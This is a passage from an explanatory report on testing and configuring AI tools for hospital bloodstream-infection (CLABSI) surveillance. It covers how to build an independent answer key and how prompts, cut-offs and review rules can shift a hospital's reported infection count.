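A hospital can remove some of its old habits from the answer key by having its own staff reread the charts without seeing the original answers. Lin, Woeltje and colleagues tried this with 664 episodes from eight intensive care units (*Multicenter evaluation of computer automated versus traditional surveillance of hospital-acquired bloodstream infections*, 2014). At each of four medical centres, a preventionist who had not covered those units during the study period audited the charts, using a worksheet that went through the criteria in order. The audit found 213 CLABSIs, compared with the 145 that routine surveillance had recorded.

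Those charts date from 2004 to 2007, before Medicare's penalties, so hospitals can undercount substantially even without that financial incentive. The kappa between routine surveillance and the audit was 0.44, and it was lowest in the units that reported the fewest infections. Kappa tends to fall when positive cases are rare, which may explain part of that pattern. However, the computer algorithm in the same study did about equally well whether the rates it produced were high or low. The units that look safest may therefore have the least reliable reports for training or testing a tool.

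Colleagues still share training and unwritten conventions, so they can make the same mistake. In North Carolina, all three preventionists classified one infection as present on admission, and the associate director then found that it was a CLABSI. If the same error occurred in one of every 64 cultures, there would be about 26 in the year's 1,658, though a single case supports only a very loose estimate. The associate director, who had 15 years' experience, also decided disputed cases. That is sensible for training, but it means a hospital manager decides the answers that will be used to score the hospital's tool.

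An outside reviewer has no stake in the score. *Implementing and validating a home-infusion central-line–associated bloodstream infection surveillance definition* (Keller, Hannum and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of the CLABSI definition for patients who receive intravenous treatment at home. Four agencies submitted every positive blood culture, 244 in all, and an experienced infection preventionist from outside the agencies classified them without knowing the agencies' answers. Using the full NHSN list of other possible sources of infection, the agencies and the reviewer agreed on 86.2% of cases, for a kappa of 0.68. Kappa was 0.66 with a shortened list and 0.72 when they ignored other sources altogether. Dropping the judgement about other sources, the most contested step, thus improved agreement only a little. Some of the remaining disagreements arose because agency staff were still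 getting used to the definition or applied an exclusion that it didn't contain.

Under the full criteria, the agencies' overall rate was 0.21 infections per 1,000 line-days and the outsider's was 0.20. As with the two reviewers who found 90 and 93 CLABSIs, the totals were nearly equal despite disagreements about individual patients, so an answer key has to be checked case by case. The outsider also saw only the documents that each agency uploaded. An organisation that selects the evidence can influence the answer even when it has no say in the verdict, so an outside panel needs access to the whole record.

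### Asking doctors what caused the infection

Doctors' judgement is an appealing answer key because hospitals want to prevent the infections that lines really cause. It can also be consistent. *A comparison of National Healthcare Safety Network surveillance definitions to physician review* describes a study at Dartmouth's medical centre in New Hampshire, where infectious disease doctors judged the source of 147 hospital-onset bloodstream infections, each in a patient with an eligible line. The first two reviews agreed on 94% of the infections, with a kappa of 0.91. The doctors all worked in one department, so doctors elsewhere might not have agreed with them as readily.

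The doctors were answering a different question from the one CMS asks. They counted 70 CLABSIs and preventionists using the NHSN rules counted 63, but only 50 patients were in both counts. The 20 that only the doctors counted are the false negatives mentioned earlier, and the 13 that only the preventionists counted are the false positives. Kappa between the two methods is about 0.55. Half of the false negatives involved *Staphylococcus aureus*, which lives on skin and often colonises catheters. Many of the false positives were abdominal, lung or urinary infections for which the chart lacked the evidence that CDC requires.

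A tool that reproduced the preventionists' NHSN classifications exactly would have scored 71% sensitivity (50 of 70) and 83% specificity (64 of 77) against the doctors' answer key. (The paper prints 79% for specificity, which doesn't match its own counts.) Adjusting the tool to raise those scores would train it to depart from the federal definition.

Using clinical judgement instead of the NHSN rules also affects the count differently from hospital to hospital. At Dartmouth, it would have raised the count from 63 to 70. *Classifying pediatric central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Monteon, Harik and colleagues, 2025) compared the NHSN classification of 136 cases at Children's National Hospital in Washington with the likely clinical source. Of the 53 cases that were CLABSIs under the rules, 29 had a different clinical explanation. Young children can't describe their symptoms, which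 makes it harder to document another source. The Houston review described earlier found a similar pattern. A hospital free to choose between the two answer keys could probably tell in advance which would make its results look better.

When a tool's output goes to NHSN, the answer key should be the NHSN rules as applied by outside reviewers. Doctors' opinions are worth recording in a separate column because they can show which infections the definition misses and give CDC grounds to change it.

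### Building the key

No study has tested a complete procedure for building such a key. The procedure below combines the safeguards that worked in these studies with fixes for their weaknesses.

1. Sample from all positive blood cultures, including those the hospital never considered reportable. DiBiase and colleagues stress this because missed infections are only found among the cases that staff cleared. A purely random sample contains few CLABSIs, though. At the 9% that Malpiedi and colleagues' reviewers found, 200 episodes would include about 18, and a tool that caught 16 of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 65% to 99%. The hospital should add extra cases of the contested kinds, such as possible pneumonias, and weight the results to allow for it.

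2. Give each chart to two preventionists who don't work for the hospital or the tool's vendor. They should work separately and use the definitions in force on the date of the infection. For each of the five steps, from the organism to another source, they write down their answer and the passage in the chart that supports it.

3. Hide the hospital's original classification, the tool's output, the other reader's answer and the unit's current infection ratio. The readers should see the whole record up to a fixed date. Notes that doctors added after a query from the infection prevention team should carry a label, so that the panel can judge the case with and without them.

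4. Settle broken rules with the manual. When Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, wrote 70 invented cases to test a model, one of them assigned the answers, two others checked them, and they resolved differences by going back to CDC's text. A real panel can send questions about the rules to NHSN, as Dartmouth's preventionists did by email. If the dispute is about the chart, a third outside reader should decide without knowing who gave which answer, and should name the criterion that decides it. Nobody in the hospital's management should have a vote.

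5. Send the third reader a random share of the cases on which the first two agreed, mixed in with the disputed ones. This is the only step that can catch an error that both readers made. It also gives a human score to set beside the tool's, which is useful because even experts fall short of 100%: in Morgan, AlShanqeeti and colleagues' *Using generative artificial intelligence to identify central line-associated bloodstream infections* (2025), a repeat expert review matched the key in 88.2% of cases.

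6. Keep doubtful cases as a class of their own. If the third reader concludes that the rules and the chart support either answer, as they might for the man with the ambiguous chest X-ray, the key should record the case as doubtful, along with both readers' original answers.

How a tool handles doubtful cases is the best indication of whether it tends to over-report or under-report infections. Suppose a panel of two readers labels 200 cases. They agree that 35 are CLABSIs and 145 are not, and split on the other 20. Two tools each catch 33 of the 35 and clear all 145, so both have 94% sensitivity and perfect specificity on the clear cases. The first tool calls 10 of the doubtful cases CLABSIs, the same proportion as in the readers' answers. The second calls only 2. The hospital would report 43 infections with the first tool and 35 with the second, but an answer key that left out the doubtful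 cases would rate the two tools as equal.

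## Testing the tool: what AI classifiers get right and wrong

None of the main published tests of language models used an answer key that strict. Most scored the model against the decisions of a hospital's own preventionists, or on invented cases with tidy charts. The tests still show fairly clearly what mistakes models make. Whether those mistakes raise or lower the infection count matters at least as much as how many there are.

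### Tests on real bloodstream infections

Miranti and colleagues describe an early test done in 2024 at Stanford, the hospital where they work. Researchers gave GPT-4 the blood culture results and two progress notes for each of 40 patients, and asked whether each case met the CLABSI definition. The preventionists had counted 20 of the cases as CLABSIs. The model identified 16 of those 20 (80% sensitivity) but correctly ruled out only 7 of the other 20 (35% specificity). In total, it counted 29 CLABSIs, nine more than the preventionists.

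In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the researchers had not given the model the deciding fact, such as an admission date or a wound culture, which was elsewhere in the chart. When they added the missing facts, sensitivity rose to 90% and specificity to 75%. These figures overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers added information only for cases they already knew it had got wrong. Even so, 75% is low. Among 200 candidate events with 40 real CLABSIs, a tool with those scores would find 36 of the real ones and add 40 false ones, for a count of 76.

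Morgan and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which 24 infection control nurses and physicians went back over 220 bloodstream infections from 11 Veterans Affairs hospitals. The AI worked from standardised prompts, clinical data and CDC's definitions. The researchers compared three ways of repeating the original review:

| Method | Cases scored as accurate | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
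|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with AI assistance | 205 of 220 | 93.2% | 89.0–96.1% |
| AI alone | 198 of 220 | 90.0% | 85.3–93.6% |
| Second expert without AI | 97 of 110 | 88.2% | 80.1–93.6% |

A method's classification was scored as accurate if it matched either the hospital's original classification or the judgement of a panel of two expert physicians. The panel reviewed a case only when at least one method disagreed with the hospital, so a mistake shared by the hospital and every method was scored as accurate.

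The confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the three methods, but the study is good evidence that the AI did about as well as another expert would have. Experts using it took a median of 14 minutes per case instead of 25, and their results varied less from hospital to hospital.

An accuracy figure doesn't show a regulator how many errors were missed infections and how many were false alarms. The AI alone was wrong on 22 of the 220 cases, so its accuracy was 90.0% however those errors were split. Suppose 100 of the cases were CLABSIs. If all 22 errors were misses, the hospitals would report 78 CLABSIs. If all were false alarms, they would report 122. With eleven of each, they would report the correct total of 100.

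Language models have also done well with children, whose infections are harder to trace to a source. *Use of a large language model for surveillance* (Stevenson, McHugh and colleagues, 2026) compared model-assisted with manual review at a paediatric medical center. They found high sensitivity and specificity for CLABSIs and for secondary bloodstream infections, and the preventionists liked the tool. It makes sense to test secondary infections separately because reviewers disagree about them most. But because manual review was the reference standard, the comparison could not reveal any bias that the tool shared with the preventionists.

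### One model, three sets of instructions

Alzyood and colleagues ran the most informative test for anyone configuring a tool. They gave GPT-5.1 Thinking, an OpenAI model from late 2025, their 70 invented cases, 28 of which met an NHSN definition. The cases covered CLABSIs, urinary infections from catheters, surgical infections, pneumonia in patients on ventilators, and *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that causes diarrhoea. The researchers first uploaded CDC's definitions, then tested every case with three prompts. The standard prompt asked for a yes or no with a brief justification. The structured prompt asked the model to summarise the findings and list which criteria the case met before answering. The constrained prompt required it to check each rule explicitly.

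| Prompt | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Infections called (28 real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.6% | 33.3% (14 of 42) | 41 |
| Structured | 88.6% | 17–19% (7 or 8 of 42) | 34 or 36 |
| Constrained | 95.7% | 7.1% (3 of 42) | 31 |

The paper states the false-positive rate for the first and last prompts, and the rest of the table can be calculated from the paper's other figures. With the same model and charts, changing the instructions cut the number of cases flagged as infections from 41 to 31. At least 24 of the 26 wrong answers were false alarms.

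Alzyood and colleagues sorted the errors into three kinds. In the first, the model used plausible clinical reasoning instead of applying the rule. One patient had a positive genetic test for *C. difficile*, but the toxin test was negative and high doses of magnesium explained the diarrhoea. Under the structured prompt, the model's output mentioned the magnesium but still counted the infection.

The second kind of error involved numbers and dates. In one case, staff had removed a central line three days before the bloodstream infection began, so the line no longer counted. With the standard prompt, the model overlooked the removal. With the structured prompt, it described the sequence correctly but still classified the infection as a CLABSI. The constrained prompt fixed all of these errors, as expected, because they come from treating a fixed limit as a guideline.

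The model's errors in attributing infections to another source were harder to fix. One patient with pneumonia had *Streptococcus pneumoniae* in both blood and sputum, which makes the bloodstream infection secondary. Under the standard prompt, the model called it a CLABSI. In a similar case, with *Klebsiella* in the blood and signs of an abdominal source, the model was wrong under all three prompts. It also gave the wrong answer every time for a patient with very few white cells, a badly inflamed gut lining and a gut organism in the blood, a combination that the CDC leaves out of the CLABSI score.

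The model was least accurate on CLABSI, at 80.4% across the three prompts, compared with 97.2% for surgical infections. Real charts would probably be harder, since the test cases were complete and well organised. The model also answered each case only once per prompt, so we can't tell how often its answer to the same prompt would change. With the constrained prompt, it found all 28 infections, but a sample that small is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 88%.

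Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with limits and dates, which would help most with the parts of the definition that ordinary software already handles well.

### Why models mostly overcall

Other tests also found higher sensitivity than specificity. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence vs Experts* (Alshanqeeti, Coffey and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI on urinary infections from catheters. It caught 20 of 21 infections but correctly ruled out only 16 of 21 non-infections. Because the sample was so small, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 53% to 92%. *The best of both worlds* used a far larger sample of 919 possible urinary infections from a hospital in St Louis. Before settling on their combination of rules and a language model, the researchers had GPT-4o make the whole decision by itself, which gave 88.7% sensitivity and 86.3% specificity.

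| Test | Infections in the answer key | Infections the model called |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford 2024, CLABSIs, two notes per patient | 20 | 29 |
| Alshanqeeti and colleagues, urinary infections | 21 | 25 |
| *The best of both worlds*, urinary infections, model alone | 291 | about 344 |
| Miranti and colleagues, surgical infections | 146 | 1,722 |

This tendency arises partly because CLABSI is the default classification. A model that overlooks an exclusion, or never receives the document that would trigger it, will usually err by classifying the case as a CLABSI. In the 2024 Stanford test, missing information led to nine false alarms and only two missed CLABSIs.

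Vocabulary also contributes to false alarms. Miranti and colleagues reread a sample of theirs and found that the model had mistaken harmless collections of fluid after surgery for infections, along with "discharge" that the notes described as bloody or serous (clear). It had also counted patients who had surgery because they already had an infection. The researchers suspect that words such as "discharge" often appear alongside infection in the text models learn from.

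The tests may exaggerate the problem. Alzyood and colleagues wrote 20 of their cases to be especially difficult, and in the difficult cases they describe, something looks like an infection but fails a rule. A test with many cases like these will mostly catch false alarms. Classifiers might well miss infections if they were tested instead on real CLABSIs that look like pneumonia.

Models do miss infections when the definition requires something they can't find. In more than half of the apparent misses by the St Louis team's combined tool, preventionists had identified a symptom that was not in the documents the tool received. In *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities*, Basnet, Mull and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to look for infections of pacemakers and similar heart devices in 100 veterans. The model recognised all 50 infections and raised no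 false alarms. But an infection counted against a procedure only if it began within 90 days, and the model got some of the dates wrong, so it correctly attributed only 39 of the 46 that qualified. Sensitivity was 82%, even after the researchers had refined the prompts.

The direction of error can even reverse within CLABSI review, depending on the question. AlShanqeeti, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for the most likely source of 52 bloodstream infections that began in hospital. (Their conference abstract is filed under the title of an unrelated study of mpox vaccination.) Experts who had seen the model's answers agreed with it in 35 cases. In five of the 17 disagreements, the experts thought the source was unknown, an answer the model rarely gave. This is a serious problem for CLABSI reporting, because a model that nearly always names a source will tend to exclude cases that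 should be counted.

Wrongly diagnosing pneumonia can have the same effect. In one of Alzyood and colleagues' cases, the radiologist reported no definite new consolidation (the dense patch that pneumonia leaves on an X-ray), but the model diagnosed ventilator-associated pneumonia under two of the three prompts. If a tool made that mistake while checking a positive blood culture for other sources, the hospital could count one fewer CLABSI. This would matter for a patient like the man with *Pseudomonas* in his blood and an ambiguous chest X-ray. A hospital that asks "Is this a CLABSI?" may therefore get a higher count than one that asks the same model "Where did these bacteria come from?"

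### Correcting the tool in one direction

A tool that overcalls infections inflates the hospital's infection rate. Alzyood and colleagues describe inflated rates as "highly undesirable for hospitals", for reasons of both quality and regulation. Hospitals already have an incentive to fix false alarms and leave missed infections uncorrected, and overcalling strengthens it.

Removing false alarms is legitimate, but it can bias the count. Suppose a tool reviews 200 candidate events, finds 38 of the 40 real CLABSIs and adds 12 false ones, for a count of 50. Staff study the false alarms and rewrite the instructions until 10 of them disappear. The new wording also misses 5 of the real infections the tool had found, but nobody notices because nobody reads the charts it clears. The count is now 35. The tool makes 9 errors instead of 14, so staff can honestly report that its accuracy has risen from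 93% to 95.5%.

Staff may also be wrong about which alarms are false. In St Louis, the combined tool flagged 41 cases that preventionists had not counted as infections. Experts reviewed the charts and found that 32 of the 41 met the NHSN definition, while 8 of the 29 infections the tool seemed to have missed did not. Both corrections together raise the number of infections from 291 to 315, or 8%. Adjusting the tool to remove all 41 flags would have made it miss 32 real infections.

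An 8% change can move a hospital from slightly better than predicted to slightly worse. For a hospital with 300 predicted infections, going from 291 to 315 would raise the SIR from 0.97 to 1.05. The St Louis team found these cases only because they investigated errors in both directions.

### What one accuracy figure hides

The clearest evidence comes from national heart disease registries in the United States. Hospitals answer hundreds of standard questions about each patient for these registries, and trained staff called abstractors find the answers in the patients' records. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had Claude models do the same from unedited records. The main phase covered 232 questions and 25 patients, and produced 4,214 results. Two certified abstractors had already answered every question independently,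 agreeing about 98% of the time. They had also sorted the questions into six categories by how much interpretation each needed.

The models' overall accuracy was 89.6%. It was 96.1% on simple questions about whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event, but 62.0% on questions about when something happened. The models gave the right reason for a patient's visit to the cardiac catheter laboratory only 12% of the time.

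This barely shows in the average because hard questions are rare. Matheson and colleagues had enough answers to analyse 157 questions individually, and only four concerned timing. Mean accuracy across the 157 was 91.5%, and it would still have been about 90% if the models had got every timing question wrong for every patient.

Twenty-five patients and four timing questions are too few for precise estimates. Carta Healthcare ran the study and supplied the abstractors, and all four authors work for the company or advise it. But *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (Zhong, Porto and colleagues, 2026), a stroke study, found a similar, smaller gap. It tested 22 models on 2,416 reports of procedures to remove clots from the brain. The best model was 94.8% accurate overall, but only 85% to 87% accurate on the severity of the stroke and the location of the blockage, which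 reports often describe indirectly.

A CLABSI tool faces the same mixture of clear and contested cases. Many candidate events can be decided from the organism, the admission date or the presence of a line, and a tool can get nearly all of those right. The contested cases are a minority, but they are the ones a hospital can most easily push towards the answer it prefers. A tool could attribute every doubtful infection to pneumonia and still be more than 90% accurate.

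A hospital also can't count on the tool to flag doubtful cases. Matheson and colleagues told the models to decline to answer when they were not confident, but the models declined only 1% of the time overall and 4.9% of the time on timing questions. Because the abstractors agreed so often, the researchers think most of the hard questions did have a right answer, scattered across several documents. But they did not measure agreement separately for the hard questions, and in CLABSI review even experts often disagree about the source of the infection.

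Leaving out cases with no clear answer makes the problem worse. When Zhong and colleagues compared the other models, they included only items for which their best model had produced a usable answer, because some reports didn't contain the information. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a hospital that tested its infection tool this way would drop the charts with the least information, and many of those would be doubtful cases.

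Pooled results are even less helpful. Mason mentions pooled sensitivities above 90% for language models in infection surveillance, and some hospitals that report 100%, but a tool that flagged every patient would also have 100% sensitivity. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review of 30 studies, gives a median performance above 90% for infection prevention tasks, but that median combines accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and other measures, so a model that flags too many infections and one that misses too many could contribute the same numbers. In *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, Mustafa, Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that people too readily take technical performance as evidence that a tool works in practice.

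### What a local test should report

A hospital needs its own test because its notes, patients and software differ from those in the studies. The results should show errors in each direction and the rule behind each error. This invented example uses the answer key from the end of the last section, which covers one year's candidate events: 35 clear CLABSIs, 145 clear non-CLABSIs and 20 doubtful cases. The table covers the 180 clear cases.

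| Rule the tool got wrong | False CLABSIs | Missed CLABSIs |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | 1 | 0 |
| Dates, including admission and repeat infections | 2 | 1 |
| Central line | 1 | 0 |
| Another source | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 5 |

The tool is right on 168 of 180 clear cases, or 93%. It counts 37 CLABSIs, two more than the answer key. The extra cases come from errors about the organism, the dates and the line, which the hospital can fix with ordinary software. Once it does, the count will fall below 35, because the tool will still have a slight tendency to attribute infections to other sources that aren't there.

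The doubtful cases need to be counted separately. Counting each as half a CLABSI, because the panel's two readers disagreed on it, adds 10 to the key, for a total of 45. The tool classifies only 4 of the doubtful cases as CLABSIs, for a total of 41. Its count for the whole year is therefore four below the key, although it was two above on the clear cases.

The last step is to convert these counts into the SIR, after weighting any extra doubtful cases back to their normal share. With 40 predicted infections, the key gives an SIR of 1.13 and the tool gives 1.03. The hospital should also show the SIR with none and with all of the doubtful cases counted. Here it ranges from 0.88 to 1.38, so how the 20 doubtful cases are counted can determine whether the hospital looks better or worse than predicted.

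There is a quick way to check published results for the same kind of imbalance:

infections the tool calls ÷ infections in the answer key = sensitivity ÷ positive predictive value

*First results of a national deployment* describes an automated CLABSI system in Swiss intensive care units with a sensitivity of 86.5% and a positive predictive value of 87.0%. The ratio of reported to actual cases is 0.99, so the system's total is almost exactly right even though it misses about one CLABSI in seven. Missed cases and false positives nearly cancel out across the whole sample, but they might not in each hospital, so a ratio near 1 can't replace the table of errors by rule.

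The test cases should be ones that nobody used while writing the instructions. The tool should classify each case several times to show whether its answers are stable. The results should include refusals and unusable answers.

The hardest requirement to meet is finding enough real infections to test the tool on. To show with 95% confidence that a tool catches at least 95% of CLABSIs, a hospital would need to test it on 59 of them without a miss. A hospital with six CLABSIs a year would take almost ten years to collect that many, and CDC would have revised the definition each year. Most hospitals will therefore have to pool their cases with other hospitals' cases and have the panel reclassify the older ones under the current rules.

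## Setting prompts, thresholds and review rules without tilting the count

After testing a tool, a hospital has to choose which notes the tool reads, which steps to leave to fixed rules, how to word the prompt, where to set the cut-off between flagged and cleared cases, and which charts people will still read. Any of these choices can change the infection count while hardly changing the tool's accuracy.

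*The best of both worlds* tested six versions of the St Louis urinary-infection tool, built at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, on the same 919 flagged cases. Infection preventionists had counted 291 infections among these cases, while the six versions' counts ranged from 244 to 344.

### What the tool reads and what fixed rules decide

Barnes-Jewish already had software that flagged patients with a urinary catheter and a positive urine culture, unless they had a confirmed urinary infection in the previous 14 days. Preventionists then read every flagged chart. In the new design, ordinary code still checks the catheter dates, the seven-day window and the temperature readings. GPT-4o's only task is to search the clinical notes for symptoms, such as pain over the bladder. The code then combines its own checks with GPT-4o's findings to produce a classification.

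The versions differ mainly in how they look for symptoms. The figures below are calculated from each version's published sensitivity and specificity, which the researchers measured by treating the preventionists' decisions as correct.

| Version | Accuracy | Real infections caught (of 291) | Infections called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature readings only | 91.0% | 226 | 244 |
| Temperature, plus key phrases in the bedside charting tables | 90.5% | 234 | 264 |
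| Rules, with GPT-4o reading passages similar in meaning to a symptom | 90.6% | 244 | 283 |
| Rules, with GPT-4o reading passages around symptom terms | 92.4% | 262 | 303 |
| Rules, with GPT-4o reading whole notes | 87.2% | 258 | 343 |
| GPT-4o applying the whole definition | 87.1% | 258 | 344 |

Letting GPT-4o apply the definition as well as find the symptoms made almost no difference (344 infections instead of 343). But when it read about 150 words on either side of a symptom term instead of whole notes, it raised about half as many false alarms and caught slightly more real infections.

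It still makes sense to leave dates and thresholds to code, because code gives the same answer every time and an auditor can read it. But code also repeats its mistakes on every chart. The Barnes-Jewish code did not count urgency or painful urination on any day when the patient had a catheter, because catheters cause those symptoms. It missed infections in six patients whose catheters had been removed earlier the same day, when the symptom should have counted.

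The choice of notes can push the count either way. The researchers gave the tool admission histories, progress notes, consultations, emergency department notes and discharge summaries. A urinary infection counts only if the patient has a symptom, so leaving out the note that records the symptom can hide an infection. CLABSI is the default classification, so a missing note is more likely to hide another source of the infection and add a case. A hospital that wanted fewer CLABSIs could give its tool every imaging report and wound note but be careless about the records that show when staff used the line. To avoid this, whoever sets up the tool should list every element of the definition, including those that would add a case to the count, and check that the tool receives the documents where staff record each element.

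The review rules should also cover missing data. The researchers excluded cases without catheter dates, which is reasonable in a study. In daily use, a person should review any case the software cannot process, because otherwise the hospital is in effect counting it as not an infection.

### Where to put the cut-off

Some tools give a probability of infection instead of a yes or no, and the hospital decides how high that probability must be before anyone reads the chart. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, uses one to look for infections after operations to implant pacemakers and similar heart devices. It is a conventional statistical model that combines billing codes, antibiotic prescriptions, laboratory orders and keywords from the notes. Reviewers read the chart if the estimated probability is 10% or more.

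Mull, Stolzmann and colleagues (2020) chose the 10% cut-off in *Novel Method to Flag Cardiac Implantable Device Infections by Integrating Text Mining* for quality improvement, not for reporting to a regulator. When they developed the model, 41 of the 47 known infections scored at least 10%. They then tested it on another 9,606 procedures, of which 299 scored above the cut-off. Reviewers read 232 of those 299 charts and found 101 infections. They also read 131 of the 9,307 charts below the cut-off and found 6 infections.

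The paper reports a sensitivity of 94.4% (101 of 107), but this covers only the charts that reviewers read, which were most of those above the threshold and only about one in seventy of those below it. The model gave 8,883 procedures a probability under 1%. Reviewers read 68 of those charts and found 2 infections. If the 68 were typical, the group contained about 260 infections, more than twice as many as the model flagged. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the real number could be anywhere from about 30 to about 900.

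Raising the cut-off can look sensible and still lower the count. At 50%, reviewers would have had 106 charts to read instead of 299, and the share that turned out to be infections would have risen from about 40% to 61%. The tool would have seemed to waste less of their time, but they would have found 65 infections instead of roughly 120.

The tool went into use in 2022, and Mull, Golenbock and colleagues (2025) evaluated it in *Cardiac Implantable Device Infection Surveillance Algorithm*. Among 12,927 procedures, reviewers had read 334 flagged charts and found 98 infections. The researchers then revised the model, which had ignored care that veterans received outside VA hospitals and had begun looking for some warning signs only several days after the operation. The new version flagged 205 cases that the old one had passed over. Reviewers read a random sample of 50 and found 37 infections.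 At that rate, about 150 of the 205 were infections, so the original system had missed more infections than it found.

Both versions flagged nearly the same number of cases, 370 and 364, so the workload did not reveal the problem, and neither did the confirmed infections. The misses were found only because someone changed the model and read charts that the old one had cleared. No payment depended on these infections, so this was an honest mistake by a team trying to find more of them.

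The second stage of a review can't find infections that the first stage has filtered out. Basnet and colleagues added GPT-4o to this system to review the flagged cases, which cut the time per chart from 25 minutes to between 5 and 7. The 82% sensitivity mentioned earlier applies only to infections that passed the 10% filter. If a filter catches 90% of infections and the model behind it catches 82% of those, the hospital finds about 74% of all infections.

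A language model that answers yes or no also has a cut-off, set by the wording of the prompt. The man with *Pseudomonas* in his blood, for example, has a chest image that might show fluid or early pneumonia. A prompt that accepts suggestive imaging as evidence of pneumonia would remove him from the CLABSI count, along with every later patient whose report was equally vague, while one that requires a definite infiltrate would keep them all in.

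### Reading only the flagged charts

The last setting is who reviews which cases. Rodriguez Nava expects that people will eventually review only the cases the AI flags, and told Mason in August 2026 that the tools are "very good at finding almost all true negatives". The argument for this is that it saves time, since chart review can take up most of a preventionist's shift. At Barnes-Jewish, the infection prevention team spends up to 60 hours a week on surveillance. WashU Medicine, the medical school whose researchers worked on the hospital's tool, gives the same reason for building it.

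Reviewing only the flagged charts can lower the reported count. For example, a hospital might have 500 candidate events in a year, of which 100 are real infections. If its tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it flags 90 of the real infections and 40 of the 400 other events, and clears the remaining 370. Preventionists review the 130 flagged charts without error, remove the 40 false alarms and report 90 infections. The other 10 infections go unreported because nobody reads those charts. If CDC predicted 100 infections for this hospital, its SIR falls from 1.00 to 0.90 even though patients are no safer.

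Rodriguez Nava is right that nearly all the cases the tool clears are true negatives, but reviewing only the positives removes false alarms without finding missed infections. Without review, the tool would make 50 errors and the hospital would report 130 infections. Positives-only review cuts the errors to 10, which makes the count much more accurate, but all 10 are missed infections, so the count is biased in the hospital's favour.

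Checking a few cleared charts helps less than you might expect. Suppose the preventionists also read a random tenth of them, 37 of the 370. On average they will find one of the ten missed infections, but the chance that they find none is about one in three:

(333/370) × (332/369) × … × (324/361) ≈ 0.34

If reviewers find no missed infections in a sample of 37 charts, there could still be as many as 27 among the 370. If there were ten missed infections, reviewers would have to read about 95 charts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

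Lowering the cut-off finds more infections with the same effort. If the hospital could reset its tool to 98% sensitivity, with specificity falling to 70%, the tool would flag 218 cases.

| Review rule | Charts read | Infections reported | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chart | 500 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Flagged only | 130 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Flagged, plus 37 random cleared charts | 167 | 91 on average | 0.91 |
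| Flagged, plus 95 random cleared charts | 225 | about 93 | 0.93 |
| Flagged only, with the lower cut-off | 218 | 98 | 0.98 |
| None: report whatever the tool flags | 0 | 130 | 1.30 |

Stanford's tool for surgical infections involved a similar trade-off. Miranti and colleagues report a specificity of only 69.4%, but the tool would have cut manual screening by 66%, about as much as the Barnes-Jewish tool. Surgical infections are rare, so even a tool that raises many false alarms can clear most patients.

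Barnes-Jewish also provides the best evidence for positives-only review. Its researchers call 90% sensitivity inadequate for surveillance, but they calculate that reading only the 303 flagged cases would have saved about two-thirds of the work. Those cases included the 32 infections that preventionists had missed. If reviewers had recognised all 32 on a second look, the hospital would have reported 294 infections, slightly more than the 291 it counted after reading all 919 charts. If they had repeated their original decisions, it would have reported 262. The true figure, after the experts' corrections, was about 315. Positives-only review with a good tool can therefore match preventionists reading every chart, but it would still undercount infections.

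Reviewers can save much of the time without skipping any charts. At the speeds Morgan and colleagues measured (25 minutes per case alone, 14 with AI), reading all 500 charts would take 208 hours without the tool and 117 with it. That saves 91 hours without losing any infections from the count, as long as reviewers really read the charts and don't just accept the tool's answer. Reading only the 130 flagged charts would take 30 hours but miss ten infections. For a hospital of this size, the extra 87 hours needed to read every chart are about two weeks of one person's work, which seems a modest amount for an unbiased count.

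Two weeks on the wards may well prevent some infections, but positives-only review would make it hard to tell. If the extra prevention work cut real infections from 100 to 95, the hospital would report about 86, and most of the apparent improvement would still come from infections left uncounted in charts that nobody had read.

### How a low-counting version gets chosen

A hospital can end up with a biased setting even if nobody wants one. Imagine that the managers at a hospital like Barnes-Jewish had decided to accept any version with at least 90% accuracy. Four of the six pass, and they call 244, 264, 283 and 303 infections. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be chance. The version that uses only temperature readings is the simplest and cheapest, needs no language model and raises the fewest false alarms, so there are respectable reasons to keep it. It also has the lowest count.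 After positives-only review it would report 226 of the 291 infections, and if CDC had predicted 291, the SIR would be 0.78. (The Barnes-Jewish researchers favoured the version that caught the most infections.)

Prompts offer many more chances to make this kind of choice, because anyone can write another one in a few minutes. In the test by Alzyood and colleagues, changing the instructions alone removed most of the false alarms. Most research on choosing among prompts comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label large collections of text and then estimate how common something is. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), two reasonable prompts led one model to different estimates of the share of texts about abortion that opposed it: 37.1% with a prompt that stressed safety, and 53.9% with one that called for step-by-step reasoning. The true figure was 67.5%.

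An accuracy test may not reveal that a prompt biases the count. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) tested four models, with up to five prompts each, on labelling 2,459 YouTube comments as rational or not. Nearly all the combinations were 84% or 85% accurate, yet all but four gave a share of rational comments that differed significantly from the human coders' figure. The paper also tested the usual remedy, which is to keep the combination with the best F1 score (a single number that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value). Across all the concepts studied, a better F1 score was not associated with less bias in the final result, and for rationality it was associated with more.

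Trying many prompts on the same cases also inflates the winner's score, because the winner will be partly lucky, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI systems that check clinical notes, revised prompts gained five to seven percentage points on 20 consultations, but the gain vanished on 47 others. Testing on a second set of cases corrects for this luck, but a prompt that consistently undercounts will undercount on the second set too, and will pass again if the only test is accuracy.

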